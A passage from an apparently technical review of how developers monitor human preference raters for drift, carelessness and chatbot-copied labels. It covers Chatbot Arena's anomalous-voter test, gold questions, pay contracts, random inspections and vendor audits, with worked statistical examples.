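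This is the clearest count of false alarms in the marking studies, but the drift was simulated. The tests also worked much better when markers became harsher or more lenient than when their scores followed quality less closely, as happens when a marker starts to guess. Guessing raises the scores of weak answers and lowers those of strong ones, so the changes can cancel in the E statistic. Donoghue and Sgammato also tried a version that prevents this by squaring the result at each score level before adding. Its detection rate was slightly lower overall, and it gave somewhat too many false alarms in a few conditions, mostly those with only 50 answers.

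A developer who re-sends old comparisons can be misled in the same way. Suppose a careful rater has a 90% chance of agreeing with the expert on each clear pair and a 60% chance on each close call, and that two-thirds of the pairs are clear. The developer selects 100 old comparisons, 50 on which the rater agreed with the expert and 50 on which they disagreed. If nothing has changed, the rater will now agree with the expert on about 76 of them. If the rater has begun to guess on half the items, the number will be about 63. Both look like an improvement on the original 50, so a before-and-after check would miss a serious decline. The developer needs to measure the 63 against the 76, which requires repeat judgments from a period when the rater was known to be careful.

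### With and without an agreed score

An examination board decides what counts as a correct score. Experts agree on scores for sample answers, and markers practise until they can reproduce them. A marker who prefers a bolder style still has to follow the rubric, so persistent disagreement with the agreed scores is a fault. Preference raters also receive detailed guidelines, but they often have no agreed score to reproduce, and their training may be much shorter.

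McClellan (2010), in *Constructed-Response Scoring*, distinguishes between reliability, which means that scores give a consistent picture of each candidate, and validity, which means that decisions based on the scores lead to the intended outcomes. A preference project could improve reliability while reducing validity. If raters learn to copy one expert's taste, they will agree with the expert more often, but users may like the resulting model less. The drift towards the mean that Hoskens and Wilson found makes examination marking fairer, but among preference raters it could erase real differences in taste while every agreement chart shows an improvement.

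Accuracy charts and pass marks should therefore carry over best to comparisons that the guidelines can settle, such as those where one answer contains a factual error or ignores an instruction. For comparisons of tone or length, accuracy charts measure how closely a rater agrees with the expert. They can still detect a sudden change in a rater's judgments, but someone has to check whether the rater has become careless or changed their mind.

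Rescoring produces the same false alarm whenever a developer selects items by a noisy first answer, even if there is no correct score. Mixing checks into ordinary work and auditing a sample after an alarm also make sense for both kinds of judgement. The stability of examination markers is a less certain guide, because they had rubrics, sample answers and supervisors who audited them. Raters without that support may drift more.

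## Evidence from deployed preference platforms and vendors

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks models using visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site then names the models. Voters have no rubric, training or supervisor. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for detecting anomalous voters and a small trial of it on real users. This is the main documented case of monitoring on a live preference platform.

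### How the Arena test works

The test compares each vote with all past votes on the same pair of models. A vote for the second model in the pair counts as 1 and a vote for the first as 0. Each new vote then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high) / (1 + number of past votes)

If 199 of 999 past votes went to the second model, another vote for it has a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2.

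One unusual vote proves little, so the test combines all of a user's votes by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in the 1920s:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

If an ordinary user's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, M grows by 2 per vote on average and, after j votes, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The test checks M at five random moments between the user's first and hundredth votes, and flags the user if M is above a limit that an ordinary user would exceed with probability α/5. Dividing by five keeps the overall chance of flagging an ordinary user at α or less, and the random timing makes it harder to cheat by behaving well just before a check.

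Comparing votes on the same pair of models partly corrects for the item mix, since users who get two closely matched models are not penalised. But it doesn't correct for differences between prompts. In a small comparison on sampled prompts, a language model judge preferred GPT-4 to Llama-2-70b-chat 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53% of the time on recommending films. A careful user who asks only about films could therefore look anomalous.

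### The trial on 50 users

Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 anomalous users, all of whom had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times. They compared these users with 25 randomly chosen users who had each cast at least 50 votes and whose prompts looked normal. The table includes the results for the looser setting, α = 0.3, from the conference version of *Chatbot Arena*. The last column applies each setting's error rates to a population in which 1% of users are anomalous.

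| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of flags that were right | Same share at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 93% | 12% |
| α = 0.3 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 72% | 3% |

Both versions of the paper report a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70% for the test, but these figures do not match the usual meaning of those terms. At α = 0.1, the test flagged 52% of the anomalous users (sensitivity) and left 96% of the normal users unflagged (specificity). The published percentages seem to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14, and the share of unflagged users who were normal, 24 of 36.

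The difference matters because both shares depend on the proportion of anomalous users, which was half in the trial. Among 10,000 users of whom 100 are anomalous, the stricter setting would flag 52 anomalous users and about 396 normal ones, so only 12% of the flags would be right. A free public site may well attract more than 1% anomalous users, and if one user in ten were anomalous, 59% of the flags would be right.

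All these figures are rough. The test falsely flagged one of 25 normal users, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, and the precision at a 1% base rate anywhere from about 3% to 80%. The anomalous users were also extreme cases, and Chiang and colleagues chose them by their prompts rather than their votes. Somebody who types "hi" a hundred times might still vote sensibly. The users the test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time, as would a rater whose attention comes and goes.

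The printed formula also gives every vote for the first model a p-value of 1, because such a vote counts as 0 and every past vote is at least that high. These votes therefore add nothing to M. If the crowd splits 80–20 on every pair and the second model is the favourite in half of them, someone voting at random adds only about 0.9 to M per vote. The limit assumes an average of 2, so the test would almost never flag them. An ordinary voter adds about 0.5, which makes eight false alarms among 25 normal users hard to explain. The site's actual code probably differed from the formula, or handled ties in a way that changed the results.

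### Unusual voters and changed voters

Even a corrected version of the test would be poorly suited to detecting drift, because it compares users with the crowd and not with their own earlier votes. It can flag someone whose minority tastes have been steady since their first vote, and it may miss someone who starts picking the longer answer without reading, because the crowd also tends to like longer answers.

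M also has no floor like the one that resets a CUSUM. Suppose a careful vote adds 2 to M on average and a careless one adds 3. At the hundredth vote, the limit for α = 0.1 is about 243. By then, M averages 300 for a user who was careless from the start, so the test will probably flag them. For a user who was careful for 70 votes and then careless for 30, M averages 230, and the test will probably miss them. The test cannot detect a change that comes after the hundredth vote.

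Most users never get that far. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. A user with three votes has only about a 14% chance of undergoing any of the five checks. Paid raters, who may give 1,000 labels a week, are much easier to monitor.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that e-values, the basis of the e-detectors described earlier, could make the test more rigorous, but the versions they tried had too little power. This is consistent with the earlier calculations, in which such guarantees required longer delays.

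At least one other platform has used the test. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar platform where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. The paper gives the same formula and says the platform excludes members of the public who fail the test, but it does not report how many failed or whether the test identified the right people.

Their other quality checks are more informative. Before opening the site to the public, they collected votes from 102 trained researchers and asked some of them to judge the same answers again at least two weeks later. The researchers gave the same verdict 94% of the time, while two people in similar fields agreed 82% of the time. The 94% is much higher than the 68% that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found after three days, and it supports using repeats as checks. If the researchers were careful both times,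 then by the formula for repeats, a fall in η from 1 to 0.5 would lower the match rate to about 72%, and about 30 repeats would be enough to detect it. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes two possible answers and the site offered four. The researchers were also specialists, so ordinary raters may be less consistent.

### What Arena does now

LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, stated in its policy (LMSYS, 2024) that its process for identifying anomalous users was public. Much less is public about the current process. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". The entry does not give the method, the threshold or the share of votes removed. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says the ranking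 code and some of the data are open, but does not mention anomalous users.

The changelog is more specific about other filters. Since July 2025, a filter for over-represented prompts has removed about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, which affects less than 4%. In January 2026, Arena began to apply its filters more consistently and reported only minimal changes in the rankings. But this is weak evidence that the filters find the right people, because rankings can stay stable despite many disagreements on individual items, as in *Whose Gold?*.

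A false flag does less harm on Arena than at a vendor, since the volunteer loses some votes but no income. But if the filter tends to remove people with unusual tastes, its errors would not cancel out, and the ranking would move towards the majority's preferences.

### Disputes over vote quality

Surge AI argues that Arena's users reward length, formatting and confidence instead of accuracy. It reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells labels from its own raters, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

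Chiang and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion about the quality of users' votes. They asked graduate students to fact-check both answers in a sample of comparisons, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Users agreed with these experts 73–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

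The two results may be compatible. The graduate students judged GPT-4-Turbo against clearly weaker models, and users preferred it in 76–81% of those battles. Agreement would probably be lower on pairs of strong models, where both answers look good and errors are harder to find. SciArena reviewed 133 public votes and judged 9% wrong and another 17% debatable.

A control chart could not settle this dispute, since it would raise no alarm about votes that have always been poor. Poor votes are also hard to find afterwards. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) argue in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that filtering voters by their agreement with others is ineffective on subjective prompts.

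Vote quality now matters beyond the leaderboard. In July 2026, Arena began using reward models based on millions of its users' votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. These reward models can reproduce any bias that the voters share.

### When everyone shifts together

Arena found two such biases after it changed how it collects votes. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. In these new comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected both biases by adding terms to its ranking formula. For the first, the chance that the left-hand answer A wins becomes

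P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b))

where b is the advantage of being on the left.

Comparing voters with one another cannot reveal shared biases like these. Position bias is unusually easy to monitor, though, because it has a natural baseline that other shared biases lack. If the site assigns sides at random, the left-hand answer should win half of the decisive votes, whatever people's tastes. A chart of that share uses every label and needs no expert.

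Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a kind of drift that would be much harder to detect, in which stress or repeated exposure to distressing material changes what raters like in an answer. Strained raters might, for example, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation over answers that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from content moderation work for the same vendor, or from comparing answers to prompts about abuse or self-harm.

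Their example of a preference that moves from 50% to 53%, described earlier, could arise if strained raters produce 20% of the labels and strain raises the preference for the validating answer by 15 percentage points:

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

If the reward model fits the labels exactly, the gap between its two scores equals the log odds of the preference, which gives the change of 0.12:

ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = 0.12

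More labels would not remove this shift, because it is an error in the average rather than random noise. Correlation between raters at the same vendor makes the shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

Agreement checks would miss this shift almost completely. Before the shift, two raters who judge such a pair independently agree 50% of the time. If both then prefer the validating answer with probability 0.53, their agreement rises only to 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%. A test of the reward model on held-out labels would also miss the shift if the same raters had produced those labels.

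A chart of how often raters choose the validating answer could detect a shift in that preference. If the labels are independent, an ordinary test with 5% false-positive and false-negative rates needs about 3,000 comparisons to distinguish 53% from 50%. If one comparison in 100 is of this kind, collecting 3,000 takes 300,000 labels, or about a week and a half of work by 200 raters. The real delay would be longer because the raters share working conditions, so their labels are not independent. The developer would also have to know in advance which feature of the answers to track.

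### Matching change-points to events

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend finding change-points in the labels and comparing their dates with changes in the guidelines, the model or the vendor's policies. Preference drift that remained after accounting for these events and for prompt topics would support their hypothesis, especially if it followed raters' recent exposure to sensitive material. Stable preferences, or a lack of drift in individual raters within sessions, would be evidence against it.

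Matching dates is weak evidence of cause when changes are frequent. If a project changes something every two weeks, and the estimated date of a change-point could be off by a week in either direction, every change-point will match some event. Introducing the new guidelines to half of the teams first, and checking whether only those teams' labels shift, would give stronger evidence.

This is still a hypothesis with a planned audit, and nobody has measured the effect. Most of the evidence that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and little comes from preference work. Their planned pilot would compare the emotional style of answers from three versions of one openly available model, but it would not examine raters or their labels, so it would not test the hypothesis directly. Testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for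 validation grows with exposure, requires records that only developers and vendors hold.

### Rising standards and changing minds

Arena provides some measured evidence of shared drift. Many models on the site are fixed versions that voters judge blind over many months, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) makes use of this. If verdicts on an unchanged model become harsher, the model cannot be the cause. The paper attributes the change to voters' rising standards.

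This resembles how OpenAI's summarisation team kept comparing the same two kinds of summary to detect labeller drift. The Arena version is less controlled because the voters and their prompts also change. If a site attracted more demanding users, its verdicts would become harsher even if no individual's standards had changed.

If voters' standards became harsher, they would still prefer the same answer in each pair, so the change would appear mainly as more votes for "both are bad". A developer who records only which answer won would miss it.

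Individual preferences can change as well. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models to predict people's answers, then measured the prediction error on later batches of ten questions. For one group of participants, predictions got worse over time in three of four settings, although at least one of the trends narrowly missed statistical significance. If a model trained on a rater's past choices becomes worse at predicting their new ones, that could therefore be another signal of drift, whether the rater has become careless or sincerely changed their mind.

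### What developers disclose

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives one of the fuller accounts of monitoring by the makers of a preference dataset. During training, 9.4% of annotators' tasks were attention tests, and annotators had to explain every choice in writing. Internal auditors and the vendor management team graded these explanations as high, medium or low quality. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted explanations, or appeared to have written explanations with AI.

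Written reasons are a useful check on raters because they don't depend on a known correct answer. A rater who prefers short answers can explain why, while one who clicked at random has to invent a reason. But written reasons are slow to read, and a rater might write a plausible one for a careless choice.

The dataset's makers mostly responded to problems by giving annotators extra guidance, but also removed more than 350 who had failed multiple checks. We cannot use this number to estimate how often annotators get worse, because it does not separate those who declined from those who were poor from the start.

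The removal rule's false alarm rate is also unclear from its description, because "continuous low-quality feedback (2+ annotations)" could mean two poor explanations in total or two in a row. Suppose the auditors wrongly grade 2% of a careful annotator's explanations as low quality. If the rule counts the total, the annotator will be removed after an average of 100 audited explanations, or about 360 annotations. If the two must be consecutive, the average rises to about 2,550 audited explanations, or some 9,100 annotations. A paid rater could complete 360 annotations in days and 9,100 in a couple of months.

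### What outsiders can analyse

To test a control chart on real preference labels, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and when. Many public datasets lack this information. *Whose Gold?* examined four preference datasets but could not use two of them in its analysis because their makers had discarded the annotators' identities. It recommends keeping every annotator's labels separate.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shares some of its votes with researchers, including the prompts, outcomes and pairs of models, after removing information that could identify users. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses Arena votes that also include a date and a code for each voter, and *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) groups votes by session to study users' first two prompts. With such data, researchers can look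 for drift shared across voters and, for the most active voters, individual changes.

They still would not show whether an alarm was right, because they lack independent evidence of when a voter changed. Developers and vendors could assemble such evidence for paid raters from their gold questions, audits and staffing records. To estimate alarm precision, they would need to publish how many alarms they raised, how many they confirmed and how many declines they found by other means. The accounts of Arena, SciArena and the dataset with written reasons include none of these counts for live monitoring.

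## How raters and vendors respond to being monitored

The delays and false alarm rates calculated so far assume that checks are typical of a rater's work and that monitoring does not change how the rater behaves. But raters know that somebody checks their labels, and their pay or their job may depend on the results. Suppose a rater begins to guess on half the items but recognises half of the checks and judges those carefully. The disagreement rate on checks then rises from 20% to 27.5% instead of 35%. The CUSUM tuned to 35% takes about 370 checks to raise an alarm instead of 99, and 370 checks take longer than a six-week contract. Monitoring can also help the developer, though, if it gives raters a reason to stay careful.

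### Paying for measured care

Liu and colleagues treat monitoring as part of a contract between a company and a rater. The company first announces how pay will depend on the results of n checks. The rater, who dislikes uncertain pay, then chooses an effort rate η by weighing expected pay against the effort of working carefully. Because the company cannot see η, its payoff is lower than it would be if effort were visible.

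The size of this shortfall depends on the form of the contract. A cut-off bonus pays a fixed extra sum if the rater passes enough checks, while linear pay rises steadily with the share passed. As n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the expression in brackets (the meaning of Θ):

- cut-off bonus: Θ(1/√(I n log n))
- linear pay: Θ(1/(I n))

Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about η. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can beat the rate for linear pay. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 divides the shortfall by ten under linear pay, but only by about four under a cut-off bonus. These rates leave out constant factors, so a bonus could still do better when there are few checks.

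The bonus does worse because the rater adapts to it. With many checks, a rater well above the cut-off is almost certain to get the bonus, and extra care earns nothing more. The rater can ease off until they are just above the cut-off, by a margin that shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n). They still risk missing the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to pay them for bearing that risk. If raters could choose only between a few fixed levels of effort, they could not ease off slightly, and the shortfall would shrink exponentially.

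An alarm threshold creates a similar temptation to guess on some items. A rater who guesses on one item in six disagrees with the expert on 25% of checks. This is below the break-even rate of the CUSUM tuned to detect 35% disagreement, so an alarm takes about 18 weeks on average.

The type of check matters too. Liu and colleagues give the information per check as

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

where c is c̄ for expert checks and 1 − δ for repeats. At η = 0.9, an expert check with c̄ = 0.6 has an I of 0.51. A repeat has 4.3 if δ is 0.02, as they assume, but only 0.14 if raters are as changeable as the ten people in the three-day retest described earlier. Paying for consistency could therefore be much better or much worse than paying for agreement.

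Linear pay also has the item-mix problem. If comparisons become closer and c̄ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a careful rater loses as much pay as if they had started guessing on half the items. Extra care then earns half as much as before, even though the work is harder.

Liu and colleagues tested these contracts only in simulations. The simulated rater can only judge carefully or guess, but a real rater whose pay depended on judging repeated comparisons consistently could always pick the longer answer and still earn full pay.

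### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend the result for cut-off bonuses to a wider class of statistical tests and conclude that a gold question should look like ordinary work and have an answer that is certain. To find candidates, they run a reward model on unlabelled pairs and keep those on which it is most confident. Experts can then remove any doubtful ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

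The two rules conflict to some extent, because a pair with a nearly certain answer is easier than most of the rater's work.

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person judged which answer was safer in each of nine pairs. Two pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

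| Gold questions | Accuracy on other pairs, both gold right | Accuracy on other pairs, at least one gold wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

They conclude that ordinary-looking gold questions are better at identifying careful people. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each person's accuracy was measured on only seven pairs, so the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of at least 5 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 4.1. The experiment also does not show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone could earn the same one. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results may not apply to close calls.

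Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and 100 gold questions. At 50 checks a week, a rater would see all 100 within two weeks. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can recognise a small gold set.

### Showing raters their results

A developer can also tell raters how they did on each gold question. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs contained 1 to 14 faces each. A gold question looked like any other until the worker submitted an answer. The worker then saw the correct boxes beside their own, with an accuracy score.

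The table gives the average overlap between the workers' boxes and the correct ones, where 100 is perfect and a missed face counts as zero.

| Condition | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No gold questions | 73.7 |
| Gold at the start only, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 |
| Gold throughout (one question in five), with a warning | 75.5 |
| Gold throughout (one question in five), with a bonus for good work | 74.7 |
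| Frequent gold at first, then one in 20, with a warning | 75.7 |
| Frequent gold at first, then one in 20, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Average quality was the same under the first two gold schedules, but the trend over time differed. Quality declined as workers completed more tasks if they saw no gold questions or saw them only at the start, and it held steady if gold questions continued throughout. Whether the consequence was a warning or a bonus made no significant difference.

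In the most successful condition, a worker who failed a gold question got another immediately, and three failures in a row could lead to a block. Some of the gain may therefore have come from removing poor workers. Many workers also left early in the conditions with visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this as a sign that quality checks put some people off. The comparison group had only 24 workers, so a few unusual people could have affected its average.

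Another of their conditions suggests that linear pay can lower quality. Workers received a small base payment and a later bonus for each face they labelled correctly, so their pay rose steadily with measured quality. Their average overlap was 59.5, compared with 73.7 for ordinary pay. Hettiachchi and colleagues think workers were reluctant to put in effort for a bonus they might never receive. Contract theory assumes that the rater believes the company's promise, which may be more realistic for a vendor's regular staff than for strangers on a marketplace.

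If visible checks do keep raters careful, they also lower the share of alarms that are real. Suppose they halve the share of raters whose quality declines each quarter, from 1% to 0.5%. At an ARL of 20,000 checks, alarm precision then falls from 24% to 13%, because there are fewer real declines but just as many false alarms. A developer who judged the charts by their precision might cancel a programme that was working.

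### Random or predictable checks

The timing of checks also affects behaviour. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator who inspects a firm that cares about its reputation. The firm's quality switches between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. A firm that knows the date of the next inspection has a strong reason to work hard just before it and little reason to work hard just after. Varas and colleagues call this "window dressing".

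When the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment, so that the firm can't use the time since the last inspection to predict the next. When the regulator mainly wants information, regular inspections are better, because a random one may come too soon after the last to reveal much. When both matter, the best policy is to wait a fixed period after inspecting each firm, then inspect some firms as soon as that period ends and the others at random times.

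A developer faces the same choice between random and regular checks. If each label has a 1-in-20 chance of being a check, a lapse of 20 labels will contain no checks 36% of the time. Making every twentieth label a check would always put one within the lapse, but raters might notice the pattern. Placing one check at a random position in each block of 20 is a reasonable compromise, since it never leaves more than 38 labels in a row unchecked. It works less well with visible gold, because a rater who has just seen a check can tell that the rest of the block has none.

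*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) provides field evidence from markets where inspectors were trying to stop the sale of hake. Sellers who faced frequent visits on a predictable schedule hid their fish about 3.5 times as often as sellers under any other combination of frequency and timing. Frequent visits gave these sellers more chances to learn the schedule.

Raters cannot hide a label after submitting it, unlike fish sellers, who can hide fish before a visit. A developer who audits every Friday can sample labels from the whole week, so a known audit date does little harm if raters cannot predict which labels the auditor will choose.

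### Labels made with a chatbot

Raters may also respond to pressure by letting a chatbot judge for them. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said people use AI "all the time" and constantly lose their jobs for it. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work.

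Most of these clues require text. If a rater only clicks on the better answer, the main remaining clue is speed, and the rater can avoid suspicion by waiting before clicking. The document also forbids reviewers from explaining their suspicions, because explanations would help people avoid detection, but this makes it harder for a rater to answer a false accusation. Cox gives no figures for how many contractors used AI or how many were wrongly accused.

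Nobody knows how often raters use language models in preference work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used one for a summarising task, but that figure may not apply to preference work because writing a summary takes more effort than choosing an answer. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, concludes that little is known about how and when crowd workers use these models.

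### When the figures improve

When a rater switches to using a chatbot, all the usual measures can improve. A chatbot does not tire, so it may give the same answer to most repeats and get nearly every gold question right. It may also agree with the expert more often than the rater did, so a CUSUM designed to detect a rise in disagreement raises no alarm.

A second CUSUM can detect the opposite change, a fall in disagreement. When tuned to a fall from 20% to 10%, it takes about 160 checks to detect one at an ARL of 20,000. Running both charts roughly doubles the number of false alarms. An alarm on the second chart is also ambiguous, because the rater may have learned the guidelines or received easier items. Neither chart will detect the switch if the chatbot agrees with the expert exactly as often as the rater did.

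A developer can reasonably welcome better labels from any source when the question is whether an answer contains a factual error. But when the question is which answer is preferred, the developer is paying raters for human preferences, and it could get a chatbot's almost for free. Suppose careful people are equally divided on a pair of answers, but a popular chatbot always picks answer A. If 20% of the labels come from the chatbot, 60% of all labels will favour A. A reward model that fits these labels will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, even though people like the two answers equally. This is more than three times the shift in the earlier example of strained raters.

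### Looking for what the chatbot missed

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect copied labels without knowing the right answers. The developer has a chatbot label the same items, then groups the items by the chatbot's answer. Within each group, the method measures how often two raters' answers to the same item match and subtracts how often their answers to different items match. Careful raters share some judgements that the chatbot does not, so their answers match more often when the item is the same. A rater who copies the chatbot gives the same answer to every item in the group, so the two rates are equal.

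For example, among the items for which the chatbot prefers A, careful raters might each have a 90% chance of picking A on seven-tenths of the items and a 20% chance on the rest.

| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 78% | 57% | 21 points |
| One careful rater, one copier | 69% | 69% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

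Plain agreement ranks the two copiers highest, while the new score puts them at zero.

In practice, a chatbot's answers vary between runs, and different chatbots share some mistakes, so copiers do not always score exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues found that when the developer used the same model as the copier, two people still had more in common than a person and a chatbot. With a different model, the method often removed less of the overlap, so a developer may have to try several models.

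A test of the method used 10,461 preference comparisons and replaced some of the labellers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the labellers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common label. The method's average AUC was 0.85, against 0.65 for plain agreement and 0.68–0.70 for three other methods. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods fell below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank cheats above honest people.

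An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify dismissing anyone. If the scores of honest and dishonest raters follow two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of honest raters catches about 43% of dishonest ones. If one rater in ten is dishonest, slightly fewer than half of the flagged raters would be dishonest. A careful rater who shares the chatbot's tastes would also get a low score.

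The method needs several people to label each item, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it on raters who switch to a chatbot partway through. It should work for a rater who copies the chatbot's answers on a random share of items, but it may fail for one who judges each pair first and then combines that judgement with the chatbot's. Many raters might do this where the rules allow it.

### Conforming to the expected answer

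Raters can come to rely less on their own judgement without breaking any rule. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared people who labelled text unaided with people who saw a language model's suggestions. When the suggested labels were already highlighted, all five annotators agreed on 38% of items, versus 8% without help. Their labels also overlapped more with the model's. A project that measured quality by agreement would record a large improvement, even though some of it came from people accepting the same suggestion.

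*Skywork-Reward-V2* reduces this risk by concentrating on pairs with objective answers. Language models check these pairs in batches before an annotator reads the answers, and the project discards any that the annotator cannot decide. Using language models this way seems much safer for facts than for matters of taste.

Expert checks can create conformity even without AI. Suppose a careful rater prefers answer A with a probability of 60%, while the expert picks it 90% of the time. A rater who answers honestly will agree with the expert on 58% of such items, while one who has learned the expert's taste and always picks A will agree on 90%. The rater may not mean to deceive anyone, since choosing what the expert would choose can look like following the guidelines. In the agreement formula, conformity raises c̄, so it can hide a fall in η.

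Visible gold may strengthen this effect because raters learn the accepted answer from it. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback biased workers towards the examples used in it. A developer can limit the harm by giving feedback only on points that the guidelines clearly decide, and by using repeated items for questions of taste.

### Vendors and audited work

A vendor has more ways to respond than a rater, because it decides who does which work. Suppose half of its raters agree with the expert on 80% of checks and the other half on 65%. The true average is 72.5%, but if the vendor knows which batches the developer will audit and gives them to the better half, the developer's chart will show 80%, and it will stay there even if the weaker half gets worse.

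This is a form of window dressing, although there is no direct evidence of how often labelling vendors do it. A manager may do it without dishonest intent, by giving the most important work to the most reliable people. The reputation model fits vendors fairly well, since a vendor's next contract depends on what the buyer believes about its quality.

The developer can test for it by having an expert check labels drawn at random from everything the vendor has delivered. If the labels are independent, about 350 are enough to distinguish 72.5% agreement from 80%, with a 5% chance of each type of error. Requiring a rater code with every label also helps, because the developer can then see whether the same people did the audited and the ordinary work. The codes would be less reliable if raters traded accounts.

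### Keeping checks typical

An expert audit of submitted labels has an advantage over gold questions because raters can't tell which items will be audited, since the developer chooses them only after the labels are submitted. The expert should not see the rater's answer first, or the expert may conform to it.

Developers need to replace gold questions regularly. If 1,000 raters each answer 50 gold questions a week, and no question is shown to more than 20 raters, the developer needs 2,500 new ones every week. Drawing them from current work keeps their topics and style up to date. Including some harder pairs makes them more typical of that work, but the correct answers to those pairs are less certain.

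Repe

ated items are easy to replenish, since any item a rater has labeled can be shown again, but the rater may remember it and give the old answer without rereading it. A longer interval makes this less likely but also gives the rater more time to honestly change their mind, so the developer should measure the normal match rate at the same interval.

Raters can know that checks exist, and what happens after a poor result, without knowing which items are checks. In the face-labelling experiment, workers knew both but could not identify a gold question until they had submitted their answer.
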